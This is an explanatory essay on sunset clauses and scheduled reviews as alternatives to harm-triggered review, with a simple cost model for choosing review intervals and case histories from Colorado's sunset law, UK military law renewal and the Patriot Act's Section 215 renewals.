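# Sunset clauses and scheduled reassessment as alternatives to harm-triggered review

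## What sunset clauses and scheduled reviews are

A sunset clause ends a law, power, public body or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause requires an evaluation by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the evaluation finds. Both schedule reconsideration in advance, whereas the more familiar practice is to leave a decision alone until something goes wrong. When harm builds up slowly, that moment may come very late or never. Whether a set date works better depends on what people do when it arrives.

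The Armed Forces Act 2006, the legal basis of military discipline in the United Kingdom, expires at the end of 2026. Mills (2026) explains in *Armed Forces Bill 2024-26*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that Parliament must pass a new act before then because the forces could not otherwise maintain their system of command, discipline and justice. The government introduced a renewal bill in January 2026, which it also used to set up a new housing service for the forces and to let victims of some offences say whether they would prefer a military or a civilian trial. In October the House of Lords voted by 259 to 173, against the government, for a minimum standard for military homes, according to Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill*. The list of papers in UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026) shows that the two Houses were still exchanging amendments on 27 November, five weeks before the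 deadline. Parliament could have legislated on military housing in any year, but the expiry date meant that it had to pass an armed forces bill in 2026.

### Terms, and two questions to ask

Reauthorizing a power means renewing it when it would otherwise expire. A clean extension is a reauthorization that changes only the end date. In Britain, Parliament renews military law with a full act every five years. In the years between, it only has to approve an Order in Council, which is an order that ministers make through the Crown. Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision* distinguishes a sunset clause in a single statute from a general sunset law, which puts many agencies or programmes on a timetable for review and reauthorization.

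Scheduled reassessment is any reconsideration that starts on a date set in advance, with or without an expiry. Harm-triggered review starts only when an incident occurs or a measured harm crosses a threshold. The default, which gets less attention than it should, is what happens if a scheduled review falls due and nobody acts. The measure either lapses or continues.

Arrangements differ in whether a date or a harm triggers the review, and in whether they lapse or continue if nobody acts. Ordinary life has examples of all four combinations.

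| | If nobody acts, it lapses | If nobody acts, it continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A date starts the review** | A fixed-term job contract ends on its last day unless both sides sign a new one. | An employee has an appraisal every January and keeps the job whether or not the manager turns up. |
| **A harm starts the review** | A circuit breaker trips on a fault, and the power stays off until someone resets it. | A diner's complaint brings an inspector, and the restaurant stays open unless the inspector closes it. |

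Once the trigger has set when a review happens, the default determines who has to do the work that follows. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), a Texas agency ends on its set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. The agency's supporters therefore have to find the votes. If the agency continued by default, its critics would have to find the votes to end it.

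Several states have dropped automatic termination. McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, a report for the research service of the US Congress, notes that Georgia, Indiana and Kansas did so but kept their evaluations. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* records another state that ended automatic six-year expiry in 1992, after which the legislature had to pass a bill to close an agency. The hearings and reports can look much the same after such a change, and people often still call the process "sunset". Bowen (2018), in *Review and Oversight of Occupational Licensing Laws and Rules*, a paper for Idaho legislators, counts 35 states with "sunset reviews" of licensing, but she defines a sunset review as a cost-benefit analysis of an existing law, rule or agency, so her count can include states where nothing expires automatically.

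### From Jefferson to Colorado

The British practice is older and, according to the government's account in *Armed Forces Bill 2026*, goes back to the Bill of Rights of 1688. Thomas Jefferson made the fullest early argument for expiry. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, dated 6 September, he asked whether one generation may bind the next, argued that it may not, and calculated how long a generation's decisions could rightly last.

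Jefferson started from the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths by age. He imagined a society in which that many people are born every year and live to the ages in the table. At any moment it holds 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 are over 21. Half of those adults will be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this to 19 years, the point at which the majority that made a decision no longer exists. He applied the figure first to public debt and then to legislation: "Every constitution, then, and every law, naturally expires at the end of 19. years."

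Jefferson used demography only to set the length of the term. The part of his letter that still matters for sunset clauses is his answer to the obvious objection that the living are already free because they can always repeal a law they dislike. He replied that repeal would be equivalent to a time limit only if the will of the majority always prevailed "fairly and without impediment". He argued that it does not, because the people cannot assemble themselves, factions take over the public councils, bribery corrupts them, and every legislative proposal meets checks. He concluded that a law with a time limit is "much more manageable" than one that somebody has to repeal. This is a good but limited argument about defaults.

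The case for expiry has a gap, because the obstacles that protect a bad law from repeal also stand in the way of renewing a good one. A faction strong enough to block a repeal may also be strong enough to push through a renewal. Expiry is the better default only where losing a good law by accident does less harm, or is easier to reverse, than keeping a bad one by accident. According to the summary that accompanies the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, Madison replied that improvements made by the dead create a debt for the living who benefit from them. Letting every law lapse would discard those improvements too.

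Congress never took up the 19-year rule, but it did write expiry dates into some laws. The Mercatus Center gives the Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798 as an early case. The idea of setting expiry dates for whole agencies came much later. McMurtry traces it to William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, under Franklin Roosevelt. Douglas proposed abolishing every agency within ten years of its creation because he expected regulators to fall under the control of the industries they regulated. Douglas recalled that Roosevelt "would always roar with delight at that" but did nothing. In 1972 Congress passed a narrower rule that ended each federal advisory committee after two years unless the government renewed it or a statute set another term.

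The political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed a "tenure of statutes" act in his 1969 book *The End of Liberalism* because he wanted better-drafted law. Legislators hand agencies vague powers, and organized interests then bargain over what those powers mean. Lowi reasoned that if a statute was about to expire, somebody would have to rewrite it clearly, with ten years of experience to draw on. On this view, a sunset clause could succeed completely even if no agency closed. Forty years later, in *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset*, he complained that reformers had taken his idea, given it a catchier name and concentrated on efficiency instead.

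The reformers belonged to Common Cause, a citizens' lobby. Its Colorado chapter conceived the first state sunset law, and a Denver lawyer, Craig Barnes, supplied the word "sunset". *Sunset Laws*, a February 1977 magazine article by Licata, reports that Governor Richard Lamm signed the bill on 22 April 1976. Denver Public Library's *Laws. Colorado. Sunset*, an index card of newspaper stories, lists the *Denver Post*'s report of the signing under the same date. The card also lists a story from that March about medical and health groups uniting against the bill. The law set end dates for 39 licensing and regulatory boards over six years. Before each date, both houses had to hold a public hearing at which the board had to show that the public needed it, and legislators had to weigh nine listed factors. If legislators did nothing, the board had a year to close its affairs or keep arguing for its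 renewal.

Other states quickly copied Colorado. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982), a survey for Common Cause, counted 35 states with sunset laws by March 1982. McMurtry gives 36 for that year, which matches the claim in Colorado Common Cause's *Our Impact* that 35 *other* states followed Colorado. The counts may differ only because some include Colorado and others don't. In 1978 the US Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill to put nearly all federal programmes on a ten-year review cycle, but it never became law. By 1990, 12 of the 36 states had stopped sunset reviews, citing among other things the cost in money and time, heavy lobbying, and disappointment that so few agencies had closed. McMurtry could confirm only 18 active state laws in 2002.

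### Telling a reassessment from a formality

Before there was any experience with sunset clauses, Licata warned that legislators run out of time at the end of a session and that renewal "might become routine". This is usually called rubber-stamping, which means renewal without new evidence, without serious consideration of refusal, or without any change that the evidence called for. Some scholars think it was the normal outcome. According to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, an Erasmus University thesis, most sunset legislation of the period was "simply rubber-stamped for extension as soon as it expired".

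The renewal rate can't settle that claim, because careful and careless reviews can produce the same rate. Suppose 100 permissions come up for renewal and 90 of them deserve to continue. A careful legislature renews those 90. A careless one refuses ten at random, so it also renews 90, but on average it keeps nine of the ten bad permissions and ends nine good ones. Even a rate of 100 per cent would be justified if every permission deserved to continue, and nobody can know whether they all did without looking at how the legislature made its decisions.

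An outside observer can see four things, which together are much more informative. Stephens's survey of nearly 1,500 agency reviews from 1976 to 1981 has material on each.

- *Someone gathered new evidence.* In the 17 states that could give a figure, the median review took 500 hours of staff time. At the other end is the Alabama House, which in 1977 voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours. That is less than a minute each. It repeated the exercise the next year.
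- *Refusal was a live possibility.* The states ended almost one in five of the agencies they reviewed. That number is less impressive than it sounds, since some were dead already: of 16 agencies that Mississippi scheduled for review in 1980, only one was functioning. But terminations can also understate the threat. A third of the states had seen agencies "cleaning shop" before their review, which is what one would expect of officials who believed that the legislature might say no.
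- *The terms changed.* Legislatures modified about one agency in three and renewed fewer than half with little or no change. A single state that renewed very large numbers untouched distorts these figures; without it, the share modified rises to almost half.
- *The outcome followed the evidence.* In about six states out of ten, officials said that the legislature accepted at least 76 per cent of the evaluators' recommendations. Where legislators voted against one, the main reason was pressure from professional associations.

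These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that *most* renewals were rubber stamps, at least for state agencies in those first years. But they deserve some suspicion, because the questionnaire was answered mostly by the officials who ran the reviews, Common Cause had campaigned for the laws, and "modified" can mean anything from a new disciplinary procedure to a trivial edit. Almost half the states also said they lacked adequate measures of how their agencies performed, so legislators may often have relied on weak evidence.

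A real reassessment also does not have to show all four signs. If a thorough review finds that a law works well, extending it unchanged is the right decision and should not count against the review. Legislators may also rewrite a law heavily for reasons unrelated to how it has worked. The match between evidence and outcome is therefore probably the most informative of the four signs, although it is also the hardest to check from outside.

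Britain's military law shows only some of the signs. Mills describes a special Commons committee that can take evidence, make visits and go through each renewal bill line by line (the committees of 2006, 2011 and 2021 published special reports; the 2016 committee did not). The five-yearly date also gives members of both Houses a dependable occasion to amend the act, and the terms do change, as the argument over housing shows. But members can hardly refuse renewal outright, because a lapse would leave the armed forces without a legal system of discipline.

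## Why a fixed date can catch harm that a threshold misses

Parliament renews military law on schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong, and doing that properly takes time it could spend on something else. That time is easiest to justify for a harm that grows too slowly to trigger a review.

### A harm that stays under the threshold

In a hypothetical example, a permission causes 100 units of harm a year at the start, and the harm grows by 2 per cent a year. The people responsible will review the permission if the harm rises by 5 per cent over the previous year. This never happens, yet after ten years the harm has risen by 21.9 per cent.

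| Years since the start | Harm | Rise over the previous year | Rise over the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 106.1 | 2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 110.4 | 2% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 121.9 | 2% | 21.9% |

Suppose a harm grows by 2 per cent a year and a review falls due in year 5. If the reviewers compare the harm only with its year 4 value, they will find a 2 per cent rise and probably conclude that all is well, even though the harm has risen 10.4 per cent since the start. A scheduled review therefore helps only if somebody records the starting value and every later review uses it as the baseline.

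The alarm would also catch the harm if it used a fixed baseline. Set at 5 per cent above the *starting* value, it would sound in year 3, two years before the review. In this example, then, a fixed date adds nothing to a well-designed alarm. It helps when the designers chose the wrong comparison, set the level too high or measured the wrong thing, because reviewers can look beyond the quantity the alarm tracks and question whether the alarm makes sense, although they may not do so.

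Making the year-on-year alarm more sensitive wouldn't help much if the measurements are noisy. If each yearly figure may be off by 3 per cent either way, a true rise of 2 per cent can't be reliably distinguished from error, and an alarm set at 1 per cent will often sound when nothing has changed. After ten years of such rises, the total increase is about 22 per cent, while the measurement error is about as large as before.

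Alexander Hamilton used a similar argument to defend the clause of the US Constitution that limits army funding to two years at a time. Gersen's law review article *Temporary Legislation* (2007) quotes his view that an army large enough to threaten liberty "could only be formed by progressive augmentations". Congress would have to approve the growth repeatedly, and each vote would give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Gersen finds this plausible but far from certain, because legislators may pass temporary measures more readily than permanent ones and look at them less closely on renewal. Hamilton's safeguard also needs a fixed baseline, because if Congress adds only a few soldiers every two years, no single increase may look alarming compared with the one before.

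### How long to wait between reviews

Frequent reviews cost money and infrequent ones let harm build up, so there is a best interval somewhere in between. To find it, assume that each review catches the problem and brings the excess harm back to zero. The excess then builds up again in a straight line, so that t years after a correction it is running at gt dollars a year. (Growth of 2 per cent a year is close to a straight line over a few years.)

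Over a cycle of T years, the excess starts at zero and ends at gT a year, so it averages gT/2. Each cycle also includes one review, which costs c, or c/T a year. Together:

yearly cost = c/T + gT/2

If a review costs c and the yearly harm grows by g each year, the total yearly cost is lowest when its derivative with respect to the review interval T, −c/T² + g/2, is zero, which gives T = √(2c/g). For a $200,000 review and yearly harm that grows by $100,000 each year, the best interval is two years. Reviews then cost $100,000 a year, and the harm averages another $100,000 a year.

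The interval does not have to be exact. With these numbers, reviewing every year or every four years brings the total to $250,000, only 25 per cent above the minimum, while reviewing every ten years brings it to $520,000. The best interval grows with the square root of the cost of a review, so a review that costs four times as much should happen half as often.

The calculation changes a lot if reviews can fail. Suppose each review catches the problem with probability p, independently of the others. A correction then takes 1/p reviews on average, but the harm grows by a factor of more than 1/p. This is because the total harm between two corrections rises with the square of the time between them, so a few long runs of missed reviews account for most of the harm. If a correction takes N reviews, the run lasts NT years and the harm in it is g(NT)²/2. The average of N is 1/p and the average of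 N² is (2−p)/p², so the harm per year is gT/2 multiplied by (2−p)/p.

If each review has a one-in-four chance of catching the problem (p = 0.25), the multiplier is 7. The two-year schedule then costs $800,000 a year instead of $200,000, and $700,000 of that is harm. More frequent reviews lower the total, but even the best interval, now about nine months, costs roughly $529,000 a year. In this model, it would be worth paying almost seven times as much for a review that always catches the problem as for one that catches it a quarter of the time.

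When reviewers rubber-stamp, p, the chance of catching the problem, is close to zero. At p = 0.05 the multiplier is 39, and at zero nobody corrects the harm and the money spent on reviews is wasted. Shortening the term can make this worse if the same staff have to rush more reviews. For example, if moving from two-year to one-year reviews halves p from 1 to 0.5 and each review still costs the same, the yearly total rises from $200,000 to $350,000.

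Real reviews aren't independent. A committee that hears the same witnesses every time will tend to keep missing the same harm, and the multiplier then understates the damage. But larger harms are easier to spot, so p should rise as the harm builds up.

### When looking is cheap and when it is expensive

The calculation so far has assumed that reviews come on fixed dates. Control engineers have compared a similar approach, measuring a signal at regular intervals, with measuring it when it passes a limit. Åström and Bernhardsson (2003), in *Systems with Lebesgue sampling*, analyse simple systems and find that measuring when the signal passes a limit gives better performance, although such systems are much harder to analyse. *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (2002) reports the same result for "some simple systems". Riemann sampling means measuring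 at regular intervals, and Lebesgue sampling means measuring when the signal passes a limit; both are named after ways of defining an integral.

A simple model illustrates how large a trigger's advantage over a fixed schedule can be. Suppose a quantity wanders randomly from its ideal value, with a variance of σ² after one year, and each correction returns it to the ideal. If corrections come every T years, the squared error averages σ²T/2. If they come whenever the quantity strays by a distance d, they occur every d²/σ² years on average, and the squared error averages d²/6. For the same number of corrections, the trigger's average squared error is one third of the schedule's. This gain comes entirely from unpredictability, because the trigger prompts corrections when they are needed. If a harm rose at a steady, known rate, the date it would reach any limit could be calculated in advance,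 and the trigger would have no advantage over the schedule.

This comparison also assumes that somebody is watching all the time for free. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2010), in *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs*, put a price on looking. In their economic model, the ideal price of a firm's product wanders at random, and the firm's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between its actual price and the ideal one. The firm pays one fee to find out what the ideal price is and another to change its own price. The best policy depends on the two fees:

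- If looking is free, the firm watches constantly and changes its price when the gap passes a threshold.
- If looking is expensive and changing the price is free, the firm looks at evenly spaced dates, and the interval grows with the square root of the cost of looking. This is the same rule as T = √(2c/g), because the expected squared gap grows in a straight line just as the excess harm did.
- If both cost money, each review sets the date of the next one. After a correction the firm waits for the longest interval. If it finds a gap too small to be worth correcting, it leaves the price alone but comes back sooner. A gap the size of one year's typical drift brings the next review forward by a year.

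The third case suggests that when reviewers find a borderline problem, it may be better to renew the permission with an earlier date for the next review than to renew it for the standard term.

The same economists compare the model with surveys of real firms. The median firm in the euro area reviewed its price a little under three times a year and changed it about once. The economists suspect that coarse survey questions exaggerate the difference, and think the true ratio of reviews to changes is between one and two. Even so, firms spend their own money on many reviews that end with no change. This is another reason not to treat an unchanged renewal as proof of rubber-stamping.

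Many public decisions take a lot of work to review. A pollution sensor can take a reading every minute, but a typical state sunset review took hundreds of hours of staff time, and nobody can run a review like that continuously. A fixed date suits such decisions better than a threshold.

Even a check that takes seconds may not happen if nobody is responsible for it. A urinary catheter stays in until someone decides to remove it, and *Urethral catheters* (van den Broek, Wille and colleagues, 2011) describes such catheters as the main cause of urinary infections acquired in healthcare. Under an automatic stop order, the order for the catheter expires on a set day unless a clinician renews it. This makes sense if putting a catheter back does less harm than leaving it in unnecessarily. But a hospital that tries this should count infections as well as days of catheter use, because the paper presents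 fewer infections only as an expected result of less use, and clinicians may renew orders out of habit.

### Sudden harm

Triggers are better for sudden harm. With reviews every two years, a harm that starts without warning on a random day continues for a year on average before the next review. Cutting the average wait to one week would take a review every two weeks, or 26 a year, which at $200,000 each would cost $5.2 million a year. An alarm that somebody answers the same day gets a faster response and probably costs far less.

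Triggers also work well where a reliable measurement already exists, people agree on what level is too high, and long periods pass with nothing to correct. In those cases, scheduled reviews would mostly waste effort. A permission can have both a trigger for sudden harm and a review date for slow harm, and the scheduled review is a good time to check that the trigger still works. Neither is enough for sudden, irreversible harm, because even an instant trigger responds only after the damage has begun.

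### Temporary laws as a way to learn

A shocking event often leads to a rushed law, and Gersen thinks expiry dates are most useful in these cases. People judge a risk partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they tend to overestimate the risk of something that has just happened. Other scholars had recommended slow procedures that would let politicians wait out the panic. Gersen doubts that politicians can usually resist the pressure to act, and points out that acting may be right. He would let them pass the law now and have it expire. This delays the long-term commitment until some of the fear has faded, though it doesn't correct anyone's beliefs.

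Gersen also argues more generally that temporary laws can reduce error. Legislators who decide again after a few years have at least as much information as before, so they are more likely to choose well, provided that the question has a right answer that facts can settle. Lobbyists who expect to return may also be more honest, because legislators they misled can punish them next time. Gersen compares temporary law with venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can stop at each one. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, propose temporary law as a kind of "nudge", alongside the default rules that regulators already use to steer people with biased judgement.

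Gersen does not recommend expiry for every law. Where the first decision is probably right, renewal takes work just to keep the law in force and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good law. He also cites a finding that expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs in 1992. Expiry dates can help get a hearing for a slow harm that might otherwise never receive one, but they leave less time for other business.

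The argument also depends on legislators using what they learn, and Gersen's examples of this are mixed. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and heavily rewrote the Superfund law on toxic waste sites when it came up for renewal in 1986. These examples refute the claim that Congress always renews laws without scrutiny, but Gersen had no systematic study to show how often it does.

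An expiry date also changes the behaviour that legislators want to learn about. People rush to use a temporary tax break before it ends, which makes it look more effective than a permanent one would be. They may also wait for a temporary regulation to expire instead of paying to comply, which makes it look useless. A measure can therefore be renewed because its temporary status made it look effective. Gersen concludes that legislators learn most from temporary laws when the new information comes from outside, for instance from scientific research. A company with a five-year permission also has a reason to behave well until renewal. Its good behaviour is welcome while it lasts, but it makes the company's record a poor guide to what it would do with a permanent permission.

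### Lobbying at every renewal

Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that laws should normally have no expiry date. Her main evidence is the "tax extenders", a group of US tax breaks that Congress passes for short periods and keeps renewing. The US tax code had fewer than two dozen expiring provisions in the early 1990s. A congressional list from 2010 had 251, of which 69 were due to expire that year.

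Each deadline gives the beneficiaries of a temporary tax break a reason to hire lobbyists and donate to legislators. US law limits how much a legislator can accept at one time, so a break that needs renewing every year or two can bring in more donations than a permanent one. Kysar quotes a lobbyist who described promising to fight for permanence, settling for a one-year extension and being hired again. A member of Congress, asked why these breaks weren't permanent, answered, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" When President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent after almost three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans asked him to extend and improve it instead.

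These stories show the incentive well but not how large it is. Kysar also cites an estimate that the extenders transfer about $30 billion a year to "a few special interests". The same groups would presumably receive most of that money even if the tax breaks were permanent, so the figure doesn't measure the extra lobbying that expiry causes.

Gersen answers that a two-year break is worth less than a permanent one, so groups will pay less for it each time, and the total they pay need not rise. He admits that cheaper laws might attract smaller groups that couldn't afford a permanent one, and calls the calculation speculative. Another legal scholar, George Yin, objects that legislators can also extract donations by threatening to repeal permanent laws. Kysar replies that this threat is weaker because repeal needs the approval of both houses and the president's signature, while a lapse requires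 no action.

Kysar has the stronger argument in this exchange. Expiry is attractive because a law lapses by default unless legislators renew it, and her reply relies on the same fact. If lapse seriously threatens a bad law, it must also seriously threaten a donor's tax break, and legislators can profit from that threat.

The tax extenders are a poor test of expiry as a way to learn, however, because Congress often gives a tax cut an end date to make it look cheaper in official estimates, which count costs only over a limited period. Kysar holds that the case against expiry is strongest for laws made temporary for budget reasons and weaker for emergencies and experiments. Gersen's presumption in favour of expiry mainly concerns newly recognized risks, so the two disagree less about those cases than the titles of their papers suggest.

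They do disagree about how people react to new risks. Kysar points out that people often react too little, because they dislike giving up what they have, give too much weight to immediate losses, and discount evidence that conflicts with their views. Legislators fought for decades over regulating lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If underreaction is the more common error for slow harms, an expiry date on a *safeguard* is dangerous, because the protection may lapse while the harm is still building. An expiry date on the *permission* to do the harmful activity avoids that problem, since the activity stops unless someone renews the permission.

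Kysar's remaining objections are less convincing. She argues that legislators can't choose the right term because they can't know in advance when a law will stop being worth having. That would be a serious problem if the date had to match that moment, but it matters less if the date only has to start a review. The formula suggests that a term twice or half the ideal length raises the cost by a quarter, which is tolerable. She also notes that Congress can amend permanent laws when the facts change, but her example, a travel ban on foreigners with HIV that Congress wrote into law in 1993, took fifteen years to lift. In *Dynamic Legislation* (2019), she turns to another remedy, procedures that make it easier for later legislators to change policy.

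*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) raises a different difficulty for the learning argument. In Oh's model, the outcome of a renewal vote depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would remain after a lapse, and not on the temporary policy itself. British military law, which Parliament can hardly refuse to renew, fits this model well. The model is theoretical, and Gersen's examples include laws that Congress rewrote at renewal. But if Oh is even partly right, better evidence will change few votes unless legislators can accept a lapse.

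## The Patriot Act's expiring powers, 2001 to 2020

The Patriot Act is the kind of rushed law for which Gersen recommended expiry dates. Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005.

Section 215 became the most disputed of the expiring powers. According to *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, intelligence investigators before 2001 could get court orders for the records of only four kinds of business: common carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. They needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended the orders to "any tangible things", and investigators only had to state that they wanted the records for an authorized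 investigation.

Two other powers were eventually set to expire on the same date. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to the next. A "lone wolf" provision, added in 2004, let investigators target a foreigner engaged in terrorism without linking that person to any group or government.

### How Section 215 came to cover nearly every phone call

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk soon after the attacks, at first under presidential authorizations rather than Section 215. The fullest public account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism measures.

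In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government, approved the NSA's phone records programme under Section 215. Certain phone companies had to hand over records of nearly all calls every day, showing the numbers, time and duration but not what anyone said. Once an NSA official had approved a number as suspicious, analysts could look up its contacts, then those numbers' contacts, then repeat the step once more. If every phone had 100 contacts, the third step could reach a million numbers.

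The Board concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the NSA's bulk collection of call records, though two of its five members filed separate statements. It reasoned that the records had no link to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that records of nearly everyone's calls could not all be "relevant" to one. The law also allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records, and had no provision for a daily supply of new ones.

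The court had to renew its order about every 90 days, or roughly 30 times by January 2014. Yet the first opinion explaining why the statute allowed the programme came in August 2013, after the press had exposed it. The reviews did have some effect. In March 2009, after about eleven renewals, the court found that the NSA's systems "were never adequately designed to comply" with its privacy rules. But frequent reviews are a weak safeguard when the reviewers depend on one side for their facts. The court had learned of the problems from the government, and former judges told the Board that they would have made better decisions about new programmes if they had heard opposing views.

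### The renewals before the leak

Congress set its own, much longer timetable for Section 215.

| Enacted | New expiry date | House vote | Senate vote | Change to Section 215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 | 251–174 | 89–10 | New standard and right to challenge orders |
| December 2009 | 28 February 2010 | In a defence spending bill | In a defence spending bill | None |
| February 2010 | 28 February 2011 | 315–97 | Voice vote | None |
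| February 2011 | 27 May 2011 | 279–143 | 86–12 | None |
| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | 250–153 | 72–23 | None |
| June 2015 | 15 December 2019 | 338–88 | 67–32 | Ban on bulk collection |
| Late 2019 | 15 March 2020 | In a stopgap funding bill | In a stopgap funding bill | None |

The 2006 renewal looks like a real reassessment. In December 2005 its supporters got only 52 of the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate, so Congress passed short extensions while the argument continued. The final act made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent but kept an expiry date on Sections 206 and 215. It also required investigators seeking records to give facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant, and, as Liu notes, it allowed a company that received an order to challenge it in court. One of three senior FBI officials had to approve requests for library or medical records.

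Librarians had fought Section 215 so hard that people called it "the library provision". Few legislators knew about the telephone programme, which was already running without relying on Section 215. About eleven weeks after the renewal, the court approved bulk collection under the new wording. The word "relevant", which was meant to limit the power, was now used by the government to justify collecting almost everything. By the signs of real reassessment described earlier, Congress did reasonably well at reviewing the law as it knew it, but it could not weigh evidence about a use of the law that the government had not yet proposed.

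The four extensions from December 2009 to May 2011 worked much less well as reassessments. Each time, Congress extended the powers unchanged, including the lone wolf provision, which the Justice Department had acknowledged in September 2009 it had never used in an investigation. An unused power can still be worth keeping for a rare case. The more serious problem was that the government knew a great deal about Section 215 that most of the members voting on it did not.

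The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board worked out what each group in Congress could read. Members of the intelligence and judiciary committees had access to the court's original order and the government's application for it. Committee rules barred everyone else from both documents. Other members could at most read a five-page briefing paper in a secure room, and they could not copy it or take their notes away. Their personal staff could not get the security clearance needed to help them.

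Anyone who read the paper would have learned the main fact, that the collection covered "substantially all" calls handled by certain companies, including calls within the United States. The paper did not explain why Section 215 allowed this, how many people a single search could reach, or how badly the NSA had broken the court's rules. The House Intelligence Committee did not pass even this paper on to the rest of the House before the vote in May 2011. On the day of the vote, Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme but could not describe it in public, told the Senate that many members had "no idea how the law is being secretly interpreted".

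The executive branch was not solely to blame. The blog emptywheel's *Administrations Own White Paper Backs Claim Mike Rogers Did Not Share Dragnet* (2013) quotes a 2009 letter in which the Justice Department urged that all members have access to the briefing paper, to inform the debate on renewal. But even members who read it could not discuss it with constituents, outside lawyers or journalists. In 2013 sixteen members of the House told the surveillance court that without its opinions Congress and the public "cannot have a meaningful debate", according to *Misc. 13-02 Reply Brief in Support* (2013), a filing in a case seeking the opinions' release. The 153 votes against the May 2011 extension show that some members would refuse renewal, but they lacked the evidence most likely to persuade others.

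### The leak, the deadline and the USA FREEDOM Act

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* revealed the programme, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Better public evidence soon followed. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it could find no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2014) records a public hearing on these findings three weeks later.

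The government argued that complete records let analysts trace a terrorist network faster than by requesting one customer's records at a time. It also argued that the records could show that a foreign plot had no American connection, which saved investigators from chasing false leads. Strict rules limited searches, and the Board found no evidence of deliberate abuse. In December 2013 a federal judge in New York accepted much of this argument and upheld the programme.

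Attacks are rare, so a tool against them could be worth having even if it produced nothing for seven years. The Board's more damaging finding was that the leads mostly duplicated what the FBI gathered by other means, which suggested that the programme would add little in future too. The Board weighed this small benefit against the loss of privacy from storing nearly everyone's calling records for five years.

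None of this led to a new law for almost two years. In November 2014, a reform bill got 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 it needed. In early 2015, EFF, a digital-rights group that campaigned against Section 215, reported that the Board still listed its first recommendation, to end the programme, as "Not implemented".

On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the programme. The court still let it continue, because the law was about to expire and the judges thought it "prudent to pause" for a debate in Congress, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*.

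On 23 May the Senate blocked both of the main options. The USA FREEDOM Act, which the House had already passed, got 57 votes, again short of the 60 it needed. A two-month clean extension failed by 45 votes to 54. All three powers then lapsed on 1 June. The Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day by 67 votes to 32, and it became law at once.

The act required each order to use a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device, so investigators could no longer demand all the records of a named phone company or a whole state. This renewal showed all four signs of reassessment: there was new evidence, the Senate had refused an extension without changes, the terms changed, and the main change matched the Board's main recommendation.

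One reading is that the scandal, rather than the expiry date, led to the USA Freedom Act. *Surveillance by default*, an article from the European digital-rights network EDRi, credits Snowden's leaks with provoking the act but criticises it for keeping almost all of Section 215. The earlier renewals support this reading, since four expiry dates passed without any change while the programme was secret. President Obama also narrowed the programme's searches in early 2014 without waiting for Congress.

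But the scandal and the approaching deadline were not enough to get a bill through the Senate in May, and the decisive vote came only after the powers had lapsed. Until then, opponents of reform could protect the bulk programme by blocking the bill. After 1 June, blocking it meant losing all three powers. The two votes aren't perfectly comparable, because the one in May was procedural and the one in June was on the bill itself. Still, the most likely explanation is that legislators got the evidence from the leak, and the lapse made inaction harmful to people who had benefited from it. Congress would probably have passed another clean extension in 2015 without the leak, and the reform might have stayed two or three votes short if the powers had not been due to expire.

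### The successor programme and the lapse of 2020

The USA FREEDOM Act replaced bulk collection with a narrower power over "call detail records". With court approval, the NSA could obtain records of a suspect's calls and of calls by people the suspect had been in contact with. FCW, a trade publication about government technology, reported that the government still collected more than 434 million records in 2018 by targeting 11 individuals, although some were duplicates.

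In June 2018 the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive, and that it was deleting three years' worth of records. It suspended the programme in early 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its review in February 2020. The programme cost $100 million and produced only two unique leads, according to the headline of a *New York Times* report on the findings, listed on the Board's *Events and Press* page. Edward Felten, a member of the Board, wrote that the NSA had "wisely" stopped because of problems with compliance and data quality.

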